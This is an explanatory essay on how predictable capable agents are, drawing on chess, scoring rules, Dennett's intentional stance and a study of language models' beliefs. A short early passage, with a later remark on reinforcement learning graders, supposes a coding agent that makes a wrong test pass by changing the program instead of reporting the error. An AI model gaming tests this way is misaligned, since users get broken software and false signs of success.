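# Does greater capability make an agent's behavior harder to predict?

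## What it means to predict an agent

Predicting an agent can mean forecasting its next action, the result its actions will bring about, or the aims it will pursue in new circumstances. These forecasts differ in difficulty, as the standard example from chess shows. An amateur playing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, will guess many of its moves wrongly but can still foresee losing. Deep Blue's programmers likewise knew that it would steer towards a win but could not intuit its exact moves, according to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. As agents grow more capable, their individual actions may become harder to predict while their results and goals stay predictable. Whether this pattern holds in general depends on what is being forecast, who is forecasting it, and with what resources.

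### Three levels of prediction

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their consequences. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes this process as backward chaining, in which the system starts from a goal, works out which actions lead to which futures, and chooses its actions accordingly. An agent's capability is how well it achieves results in a particular domain. Deep Blue, for example, was highly capable at chess but could not drive.

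The predictor is whoever or whatever forecasts the agent's behavior. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field devoted to anticipating AI systems' performance and safety, lists three possible predictors: people, the AI system itself, and a separate model that learns from the system's record. Predictors differ in skill, information and computing time, and changing any of these can make the same agent more or less predictable.

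Suppose a programmer's software project fails one automated test, a short piece of code that checks whether the rest of the program gives the right answer. The programmer gives the project to a coding agent, which can read files, edit them and run commands, and asks it to make the test pass.

Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a failing test pass. Action-level prediction is about what the agent will do next, such as run the test to see the error message, open the file that the test refers to, or search the project for a function's name. Outcome-level prediction is about what the session will bring about, such as whether the test passes an hour later. Goal-level prediction is about what the agent will aim for when circumstances change. For example, the test itself might be wrong because whoever wrote it mistyped the expected answer. An agent that aims for working software would report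 the mistake, while an agent that aims only for a passing test would change the program to give the incorrect answer. Both agents behave alike on ordinary tasks, so a predictor can't use a long record of passed tests to tell which kind of agent it is.

Outcomes can seem easier to predict than individual actions partly because there are fewer possible answers. A chess game has three possible results, while a typical position has many more legal moves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes in *Belief in Intelligence* that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast space of possible final positions. Nobody could name the exact final position in advance. A fair comparison between predicting outcomes and predicting actions must therefore measure how much better the predictor does at each than a blind guess would.

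### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast divides 100% among the possible outcomes. One virtue of such forecasts is calibration. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a predictor as calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability p, a proportion of about p occur. If the events a forecaster rates at 30% happen 80% of the time, the forecaster is unreliable.

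A forecast can be calibrated without containing any information about the agent. Arbital gives the example of a chess position in which Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the predictor assigns 5% to each. Exactly one of the 20 will occur, so 5% of the moves rated at 5% occur, and the forecast is guaranteed to be calibrated. It would be just as calibrated for a beginner or for a machine that picked moves at random.

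The forecast lacks sharpness, the concentration of probability on few possibilities. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show that a calibration check can miss this. In their simulation, the state of the atmosphere is a number drawn at random each day, and the weather is then drawn from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster sees the state and announces the correct curve. A second forecaster ignores the state and announces the same wide curve every day, the long-run distribution of all weather. Over 10,000 days, both pass a standard calibration check. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

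Surprisal combines both qualities in a single number. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, log(1/P), where P is the probability the predictor assigned to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. An event forecast at 100% has a surprisal of 0 bits, one forecast at 50% has 1 bit, and one forecast at 5% has 4.32 bits. Higher values mean worse forecasts. In the simulation, the forecaster who ignores the atmosphere averages half a bit more surprisal per day than the ideal forecaster.

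Entropy is the average surprisal a forecaster should expect if the forecast's probabilities are right. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so an even forecast over them has an entropy of 4.32 bits. A forecast that puts 90% on one move and splits the rest evenly among the other 19 has an entropy of about 0.9 bits.

A position can have low entropy and still produce a large surprise. *Entropy in the Opening*, an essay on the chess website Lichess, analyzes a game between Magnus Carlsen and Teimour Radjabov using move frequencies from past master games. In one position, earlier players had made the same pawn move in 430 of 462 games, which gives that move a surprisal of 0.10 bits. Radjabov moved a bishop instead, for a surprisal of at least 3.85 bits. The method gives probability zero to a move nobody has played before, so the surprisal is infinite if someone plays it. This weakness matters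 for strong agents, and any predictor who works from past frequencies has to reserve some probability for new actions.

Surprisals add up over a sequence because probabilities multiply. If a predictor averages 1 bit of surprisal per step on a 50-step coding session, it gave the exact path the agent took a probability of 1 in 2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. The full path of a long task is therefore almost impossible to predict, even for a predictor that does well at every step. Agents that can work for longer become less predictable in this sense, even if each step is as predictable as before.

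If a predictor knows only how often an agent succeeds, greater capability makes the outcome harder to predict until the agent succeeds half the time, and easier after that. For a coding agent that makes the test pass 5% of the time, the predictor's average surprisal is 0.29 bits. It rises to 1 bit at 50% and falls back to 0.29 bits at 95%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about the extremes, where a system always succeeds or always fails and its outcome is therefore certain.

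Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both how predictable the situations were and how good the forecaster was. Weather, for example, is easier to forecast in some places and seasons than in others. The same problem affects comparisons between agents, because if a strong player's games happen to contain more positions with only one sensible move, that player will look more predictable for reasons unrelated to skill.

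### Why forecasts fail

A prediction of an agent's behavior can be wrong because the agent behaves randomly, because the predictor lacks information, or because the predictor has all the relevant facts but has not worked out what follows from them. The third case is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

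Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish missing information from logical uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. If the output depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the observer is missing information and has to look at the coin to get it. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, the observer is logically uncertain, and can work out the answer by thinking longer.

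Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about a digit of π. It requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and a true statement about a digit of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. A perfect probabilistic reasoner would therefore have to be equally certain of both. Real predictors cannot meet that standard, so for a remote digit they should give each of the ten possibilities about 10%. This is the same kind of even forecast as the one over chess moves, and in this case it is the best available.

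The mathematics of surprisal shows which part of a failed forecast belongs to the agent. Let q be the probabilities with which the agent really acts, given everything about its situation, and p the predictor's forecast. The predictor's average surprisal is then

$$\sum_x q(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)} = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p)$$

H(q) is the entropy of the agent's own behavior. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from forecasting p when the truth is q, and it is zero only when the two agree. Suppose the coding agent starts by running the test 70% of the time and opening a file the other 30%. The best possible forecaster has an average loss of 0.88 bits, which is H(q). A forecaster who gives each action a 50% chance has an average loss of 1 bit, and the extra 0.12 bits are D(q‖p), the part due to the forecaster's error.

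Improving the predictor can reduce uncertainty about an agent's behavior even if the agent stays the same. A predictor that has every file in the project and every instruction the agent has received is no longer missing information. If it also has an exact copy of the agent and the time to run it, it has no logical uncertainty either. But if the agent makes random choices, no improvement in the predictor can remove the uncertainty they create. Of the three sources of uncertainty, only randomness depends on the agent alone, while the other two also depend on the particular predictor.

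*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can reach with a given amount of data and computing. A deterministic system therefore has zero unpredictability for a predictor with no limits, but may have high unpredictability for any predictor with realistic limits. For example, an amateur who has a deterministic chess engine's code and can see the whole board lacks only the computation needed to predict its next move. A second computer running the same code would predict the move every time.

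Even randomness in a computer usually depends on the observer. Programs that need random numbers mostly get them from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence. Finzi and colleagues explain that without the seed, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the output of a strong generator from true randomness. For an outside predictor, the sequence is therefore random in practice, but anyone who has the seed, such as an operator who recorded it, can reproduce the sequence exactly.

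People are poor judges of how random a system is, so their sense of knowing what it will do is no substitute for scored forecasts. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had 200 participants work with a program that classifies the sentiment of texts, and varied how randomly it behaved. More randomness made the participants' predictions worse, but did not make the program feel less predictable to them. Explanations of the program's outputs changed how predictable it felt to participants, but not how accurately they predicted it. Participants who found the program more predictable still tended to predict it better.

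### Language models as agents

Most current AI agents, including coding agents, run on a language model, which is itself a predictor of text. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first phase of training, the model processes enormous amounts of text while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to lower the surprisal of the token that actually came next.

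To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, is why the same question can get two different answers. A different token early in the answer can change everything after it. Developers can reduce the randomness, or remove most of the variation by having the software always choose the most probable token.

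Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the output joins the text the model processes next. A predictor who cannot see that output is missing information the agent has. An agent's wording can vary without changing its actions. For example, two runs of a coding agent may phrase every comment differently but execute the same commands. However, a one-token difference can also determine whether the agent edits the program or the test.

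Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act or answer. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so this reasoning affects what the model finally does. Reading it often helps a predictor, but the reasoning is also sampled, so it may differ from run to run.

Reinforcement learning is a further phase of training. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. For coding, the grader may simply run the tests. A model trained to imitate human text tends to write what a person might have written, so people can use their familiarity with human writing to predict it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use whatever methods earn a high score, including ones no person would have thought of. It also affects goal-level prediction, because a grader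 that checks only test results gives the same reward for working software and for a trick that makes the tests pass.

### The next act and the next generation

Forecasting what an existing agent will do differs from forecasting what agents not yet built will be able to do. A predictor can study an existing agent's record, read its instructions, and perhaps run a copy of it, but an agent that hasn't been built can't be run. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* covers both kinds of forecast under one formal scheme and separates them by how far ahead the forecast reaches and whether the system exists. One of its examples is a filter that judges, before a model answers a particular prompt, whether the answer will be unsafe. Another is a company that wants to estimate the accuracy of its next model from the amounts of computing and data it plans to use.

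An accurate forecast of one kind does not guarantee an accurate forecast of the other. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each of which performs at 62.5% on average across all conditions. One system's results can be predicted almost perfectly from how winding the road is, and another's from the amount of fog. Predicting the results of two more requires both facts, and the last two show no pattern that a simple predictor can find. Someone who had forecast the 62.5% exactly, years in advance, would still not know from that figure which of these cars to trust on a foggy, winding road.

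## Predicting a system by assuming it is rational

A chess player facing a computer usually can't inspect its program and wouldn't have time to work through it by hand. The player can still anticipate many of its replies by asking what a good player would do in the same position. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) generalized this approach to predicting people, animals and machines. The method is better suited to agents that make fewer mistakes, but the predictor also has to know what would count as a mistake.

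### Three stances towards one machine

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting a chess computer and calls them stances, because the same person can switch between them at will.

A predictor who takes the physical stance works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. For a chess computer, that means tracing the electrical effects of a typed move through every circuit until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many variables for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance to predict breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as a computer not responding because it isn't plugged in.

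From the design stance, the predictor ignores what a machine is made of and assumes that each part will do its job. Someone who knows a chess program's instructions can follow them to predict its next move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock, where almost anyone can tell from the outside when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks, and predicting what the clock will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics.

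The intentional stance adds the assumption that the design is a good one, so that the machine will do whatever is most rational given its goals and information. ("Intentional" is a philosophers' term for mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.) In *True Believers* the method has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
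3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that it will do that.

For a chess computer, the desires are checkmate and lesser aims such as winning pieces. The beliefs cover the rules and the position on the board, and may include facts about the opponent. Dennett notes that the best move may depend on whether the computer has the information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead.

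The same steps apply to the coding agent that has to make a failing test pass. After running the test, it has the error message, and if the message names a file, a sensible agent with that purpose would open the file. A predictor can forecast this without knowing anything about the language model inside. But the forecast depends on which desire the predictor attributes to the agent. If the test itself is wrong, the predictor must first decide whether the agent wants working software or only a passing test.

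Predicting a computer this way doesn't require deciding whether it really has beliefs. Dennett notes that the calculation is the same if one speaks of an "information-store" and "goal-specifications" instead. The attribution is useful only if it yields predictions that the predictor didn't already have. Dennett's example of one that fails this test is the lectern in the room where he is speaking. One could correctly predict that the lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. But everyone already knew it would stay put, and Dennett chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

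### Why the designers could not predict their own programs

According to Dennett, the best chess programs had become too complex by 1971 for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. The designers had written every instruction, so their difficulty was logical uncertainty rather than missing information.

Someone playing a board game against a program could find out its next move by running the program on a second computer, but players rarely have one at hand. Their best remaining hope of predicting the move is to look for the most rational one.

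The intentional stance saves so much work because the predictor looks for the best move directly, without retracing the computer's calculation, and assumes the computer has found it too. The accuracy of the prediction therefore depends on how well the predictor plays chess.

Dennett lists several ways that predicting a computer's move by assuming it is rational can fail. The predictor may be wrong about the computer's information or goals, several moves may be equally good, or the predictor may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. He calls these predictions "very precarious" and says they come true often enough to be useful because the programmers are skilled.

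How often a forecast is right depends on both the agent's skill and the predictor's. Suppose that, in chess positions with exactly one best move, the agent finds it in a proportion *c* of positions and the predictor finds it in a proportion *k*. Suppose also, for now, that their successes are independent and that they never choose the same wrong move. The forecast is then right in a proportion *k* × *c* of positions. If the predictor finds the best move 40% of the time, an agent that improves from *c* = 0.5 to *c* = 1 doubles the share of correct forecasts from 20% to 40%. The share can't rise above 40% unless the predictor improves, because the agent now always finds the best move and every wrong forecast comes from the predictor missing it.

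Real players do choose the same wrong moves, so a stronger agent can be harder to predict than a weak one. Suppose an opponent leaves a pawn undefended as bait. An amateur who would take the pawn expects others to take it too. This forecast is right for another amateur who misses the trap, but wrong for a master who sees it and plays something else. A predictor whose judgment matched the agent's exactly, mistakes included, would guess every move correctly. When an agent improves beyond its predictor, it stops making the mistakes they shared, and the predictor loses those correct guesses. Researchers can use records of chess games to test whether this loss outweighs the gain in predictability from fewer blunders.

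The ceiling disappears when a move is forced, which is Dennett's term for positions where one move is clearly best. If one player captures a queen and the other can safely take back, even a weak predictor will expect the recapture. A beginner might overlook it, but a master almost never would, so in such positions greater capability makes the action itself easier for nearly any predictor to anticipate.

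### Shortlists and coarser forecasts

The method is still useful when no move is forced. Dennett observes that a typical position has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything in their favor. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, six of them plausible. An even forecast over all 30 has a surprisal of 4.9 bits whichever move the agent picks. A forecast that spreads 90% evenly over the six plausible moves and 10% evenly over the other 24 has a surprisal of 2.7 bits if the agent picks a plausible move and 7.9 bits if it doesn't. The second forecast therefore has lower average surprisal if the agent picks one of the six plausible moves more than about 58% of the time.

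Drawing up the list takes chess skill too. A strong agent rarely plays a move without merit, which helps the predictor. But it may play a move that the predictor left off the list because the predictor couldn't see its merits.

Less specific forecasts depend less on skill. Dennett concedes that the intentional stance can't predict a stockbroker's exact trades or the exact words of a politician's speech, but it can support confident forecasts that the broker will not buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against the party. He considers this lack of detail a strength, because a forecast that doesn't depend on how someone will do something can be the basis for further forecasts.

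His example is a US secretary of state who announces that he is a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Nothing like this has ever happened, so past frequencies are no guide. But anyone can predict that the president would confer with the cabinet, that the secretary would lose his duties pending investigations, that reporters would write about it, and that readers would send letters about the resulting editorials. Anyone making these predictions assumes that people have ordinary aims and know what has just happened, and cannot predict details such as the wording of the letters this way.

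### The Martian who predicts by physics alone

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if people use the intentional stance only because they can't do the physics, beliefs and desires might seem to be no more than an aid for weak predictors. Dennett develops this objection in *True Believers*. Suppose Martians understood human beings as well as clever engineers understand a thermostat. They could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing value of the Dow Jones index, without ever needing to treat anyone as having a belief.

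Dennett replies that these Martians would still miss something real. They can predict the exact motions of a broker's fingers and vocal cords when the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other motions, by this broker or another, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see that all these motions count as the same order has missed a pattern in human behavior. The pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it, so Dennett concludes that observers are free to choose a stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

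He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs. Gardner answer her telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells them to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying wine. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of events, including how the car will brake at an intersection five miles away to avoid a crash. The human's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

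Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who bets with a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Even so, the human needs far less information to predict the same result: one side of a telephone call, rather than a complete physical description of several miles of road. The human's prediction holds for any route, any wine shop and any amount of traffic short of a disaster. It is also much less detailed, because only the Martian could say where the car will be at every second.

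Knowing which details don't matter also helps when circumstances change. Dennett asks what would happen if someone trained a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar for food, and then moved the bar an inch farther away. Someone who had learned only which movements follow a signal would expect the mouse to take four steps and jab its nose into empty air, while someone who assumed that the mouse wants the food would expect a fifth step. Though only a thought experiment, the example shows how attributing a goal can extend a forecast to situations that haven't been observed.

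### Agents that reason badly

The intentional stance assumes that agents are rational, but real agents make mistakes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), the philosopher Stephen Stich argues that this problem is devastating. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. No person meets this standard, and everyday explanations of behavior often depend on how people fall short of it. For example, an astronaut may send a spacecraft into a spin after seeing a nearby asteroid through the window and then forgetting to allow for its gravity. This explanation makes sense, but it requires the astronaut to have a belief and fail to use it, which an ideally rational agent could not do.

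Another of Stich's cases is an engineer named Oscar, who has to stop any factory operation that might cause an explosion. The data on Oscar's desk logically entail an equation that every safety engineer would recognize as a sign of trouble. Nobody knows this, because the proof depends on a theorem that a mathematician will publish only six months after the explosion. A predictor who assumed perfect rationality would expect Oscar to halt the operation, but he quite reasonably lets it go ahead.

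Dennett set the standard so high because attributing beliefs to an agent predicts nothing if the agent might fail to draw any particular conclusion from them. The predictor then can't rule out that the agent will do something utterly stupid. For example, a mouse that believes there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, will avoid the left only if it puts the two beliefs together.

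Stich finds two answers to the objection in Dennett's writings. One, the hard line, is to keep the ideal of rationality and treat failures as exceptions. When a person does something unexpected, observers first suppose the person either had not heard or wanted something else. Only later do they question the person's rationality. In extreme cases they stop attributing beliefs and look for patterns in the person's responses, which is a kind of design stance. For people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett says there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe.

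Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. The customer's natural first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. People attribute ordinary reasoning mistakes to others all the time while still attributing beliefs and desires to them.

Another argument for the hard line is based on evolution. Dennett argues that people have evolved to believe what they ought to believe, so departures from rationality should be rare. Stich objects that natural selection favors useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill once after eating a food and then treats every similar food as poisonous will hold many false beliefs, but it may live longer as a result.

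The soft line starts from perfect rationality and corrects it with experience. *True Believers* recommends this approach, in which the predictor lowers the estimate of an agent's rationality as circumstances require. But Dennett had earlier resisted making an allowance for error part of the theory. He wrote that this would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, under which a game counts as legal if it has no more than a fixed number of illegal moves. Poor players who make three unnoticed illegal moves per game are still playing ordinary chess, but badly. Predicting their illegal moves requires studying their habits, which means leaving the intentional stance. In another 1981 essay, which Stich quotes, Dennett grants that everyone learns about such habits from experience and constantly uses that knowledge, on top of a framework that still assumes rationality.

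Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks people judge others by comparison with themselves, which explains why they find some errors much harder to accept than others. Everyone can imagine getting a sum wrong, so that error is easy to accept. But suppose a worker called Otto has memorized the instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. If he says that he remembered the instruction and saw the light, but that ordering an evacuation never occurred to him, nobody will believe him, because nobody can imagine making that mistake.

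The dispute matters for prediction when an agent reasons very differently from its predictor. If Stich is right about how people forecast each other, their forecasts will be worst for minds unlike their own, whether weaker or stronger. Dennett's version gives the predictor a standard that doesn't depend on resemblance, so in principle it applies to a Martian as well as a neighbor. In practice it has the same limit as in the chess example, because a predictor may be sure that a much stronger agent will draw the right conclusion and still not know what that conclusion is. The objection about irrationality weakens as agents improve, at least in the domain where they improve, because the predictor has fewer lapses to correct for.

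### A direct test on language models

According to Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behavior, and we can measure how well such predictions work. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* for nine models, from small ones such as Gemma 3 4B up to GPT-5.6 Terra. They tested whether a single number for how strongly a model believes something is enough to predict its answers to many differently worded questions.

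The questions came from three domains. In the medical domain, the model gets facts such as a patient's age, weight and health history, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second domain uses transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which some players are secretly on the werewolves' side and the rest try to identify them. The model gets the information available to one innocent player, and the unknown is whether a particular other player is a werewolf. In the scientific domain, the model gets a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

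Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from every model. Three were assessments: a probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came from three framings, each with four levels of strictness. For example, the model might be told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, told that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or offered a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

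These three versions are the same problem in different words. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 4*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 20%. The costs lead to the same threshold. An agent that cares only about the expected result should therefore give the same answer in all three framings.

The statistical model gives every case a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which represents the language model's degree of belief. The probability that the language model says yes to decision *j* then depends on *z* alone:

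$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \beta_j>0$$

Here logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which maps probabilities onto the whole number line. The constants α and β together set the level of belief at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no, and β sets how sharply its answers change around that level. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief that the patient is sick always makes a decision to screen more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behavior, and a good fit would be little evidence about belief.

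Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on part of the data and tested the predictions on the 20% of cases they had set aside. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three assessments and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions to predict the assessments.

The main measure of the predictions' accuracy was concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers from the language model that the forecast put in the right order. Guessing gives a concordance of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with a general index of model capability. Adding a second hidden number or a more flexible curve did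 not detectably improve the predictions.

Weaker models tended to say yes more often as *z* rose, but only loosely. Stronger models came closer to a sharp threshold, saying no below it and yes above it. As an invented example, suppose that a model's belief is 30% and its threshold is 20%. With β = 1 it says yes 63% of the time, so even the best forecaster has an average surprisal of 0.95 bits. With β = 5 it says yes 94% of the time, and the best forecaster's average surprisal falls to 0.34 bits.

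Smolin and Wilder then ran a harder test, in which the observer had no examples of the same kind to learn from. They fitted their statistical model on two of the framings and predicted answers in the third, did the same with domains, and then changed both at once. For a framing the observer had never seen, they replaced the fitted threshold with the one the instructions implied. This is very close to the last step of Dennett's method, in which the observer works out what an agent with that belief and those payoffs ought to do. Predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, with concordance close to 1 when *z* came from the models' other decisions. For less capable models, accuracy fell well below its level when the observer had examples to learn from.

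Many of the weaker models needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the prompt described the decision as a bet, although the payoffs were equivalent. An observer who has seen a model's earlier bets can correct for this error. This is the situation the soft line describes, in which experience of an agent's particular failings has to supplement the assumption that it is rational. These framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

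Part of the variation came from chance. For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then several probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the passages. Predictions were generally better when the evidence came from the same passage as the answer to be predicted. An observer who knows the model and the case but hasn't seen the reasoning in this run is therefore missing information.

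The experiment covered only questions that concerned a yes-or-no unknown and called for a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the same method could predict a coding agent's fiftieth command. The nine models also came from several developers, so capability was not the only difference between them.

The forecasts also drew on the same model's other answers about the same case. An observer with no medical knowledge could therefore predict medical decisions, because the model had in effect already provided its diagnosis. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers together. But the observer never had to forecast the model's conclusions about a patient before asking it anything. That would take some skill at diagnosis, so the predictor's own ability would again limit the accuracy of the forecasts. The prompts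 also supplied the threshold or the payoffs in 12 of the 13 decisions, so the experiment tested the coherence of the models' beliefs much more than that of their values.

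## Surer of the result, less sure of the move

The idea that people can't foresee what a smarter mind will do came to AI theory from science fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge, later a mathematician and novelist, was a high-school senior who wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. As he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he started with a part of the plot about a chimpanzee, the only part his younger sister didn't find dull. The editor John W. Campbell bought that story for the magazine *Analog*, and Vinge planned to follow it with the "important" one, which had a human hero.

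Vernor Vinge never wrote his story about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital quotes this account at the head of its article on Vingean uncertainty. Vinge came to think that forecasting in general breaks down once minds greater than human ones exist. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he says that Mark Twain, brought to the 21st century, would understand it within a day or two, but nobody could ever explain it to a goldfish. Even in this early form, the claim depended on who was predicting. A friend in robotics replied that the future would be intelligible to people whose own intelligence rose along with it.

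*If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025) calls Campbell's verdict silly because writers can describe superhuman characters by what they do. Campbell himself had already published such stories. In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, an operation turns a janitor into a genius who learns new languages and excels academically. But these are mostly descriptions of results. A novelist who plays chess badly can write that a heroine beat the world champion, but would need to play as well as she does to invent the moves of the game.

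### What it means to think Kasparov is better

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only pick the move that looks best to them, so they make the same prediction for both players. It is then unclear what it means for the amateur to believe that Kasparov is the better player.

Yudkowsky answers that the belief is a forecast of the result. The more strongly the amateur holds it, the more probability they assign to final positions in which Kasparov has won. For example, the amateur might assign 70% to a win for Kasparov, 25% to a draw and 5% to a win for Mr. G. That forecast has an entropy of 1.08 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for an even split over the three results. A long series of games would show how accurate it was. The amateur's forecasts of single moves could not test the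 belief, because they are the same for both players.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a local friend drives a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict which way the friend will turn at any intersection, but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger can predict this without knowing where the drive starts, because the friend wants to get there, can plan a route and knows the city. Most forecasts of physical systems do require a starting state. To predict where the planets will be, an astronomer starts from their present positions and calculates forward step by step.

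Readers of the post doubted that this was remarkable. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and no intelligence is involved. Another replied that someone who knew the chance of the ball going left or right at each bumper could work out from those chances alone that it would reach the bottom. The amateur can't work out that Kasparov will win in the same way from their probabilities for his moves.

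A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. You can predict the temperature of a room set to 20°C as long as the system works, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader argued that all control systems have predictable results and unpredictable actions.

The thermostat comparison fits the drive to the airport better than the chess game. Someone who can't predict when the thermostat will switch lacks information about the weather, just as the passenger lacks a map. With a map, the passenger could guess most of the turns, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the driver being cleverer. In chess, the amateur sees the same board as Kasparov and still can't tell what he will play. Only the chess game shows that greater capability can make an agent's actions hard to predict.

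### A player built from the amateur's forecasts

In another post that year, Yudkowsky described an imaginary opponent built from a weak player's forecasts. Arbital calls its version RandomBlue. At each turn, an amateur assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. The amateur's forecast for RandomBlue's next move is therefore always the same as the forecast for Deep Blue's.

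The amateur still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If the amateur puts a 10% probability on blunders at each turn, RandomBlue has about a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of getting through 40 moves without a blunder, and makes four on average. RandomBlue is a worse player than even the amateur. The amateur would always choose the move that looked best, while RandomBlue chooses it only as often as the amateur expects Deep Blue to play it.

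The amateur's average surprisal can be the same against both opponents, but for different reasons. RandomBlue moves with exactly the probabilities in the amateur's forecast, so D(q‖p), the loss from forecasting error, is zero, and all the surprisal comes from H(q), the opponent's randomness. If Deep Blue always plays the same move in the same position, H(q) is zero, and the amateur is surprised only because he or she can't work out what that move is.

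A reasoner with unlimited computing time couldn't expect different results from these two opponents. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

$$P(m_1,\dots,m_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(m_t\mid m_1,\dots,m_{t-1})$$

The opponent's chance of winning is the sum of these products over all the games the opponent wins. If two opponents have the same probabilities at every step, and the amateur would answer their moves in the same way, their chances of winning must be equal.

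No human can add up that many games, so the amateur forecasts the moves from a limited understanding of chess and forecasts the result from Deep Blue's record. The two forecasts are inconsistent, but the amateur never does the calculation that would reveal this. The example therefore depends on logical uncertainty. According to Arbital, the amateur's beliefs about the result are not fully contained in the probabilities for the moves.

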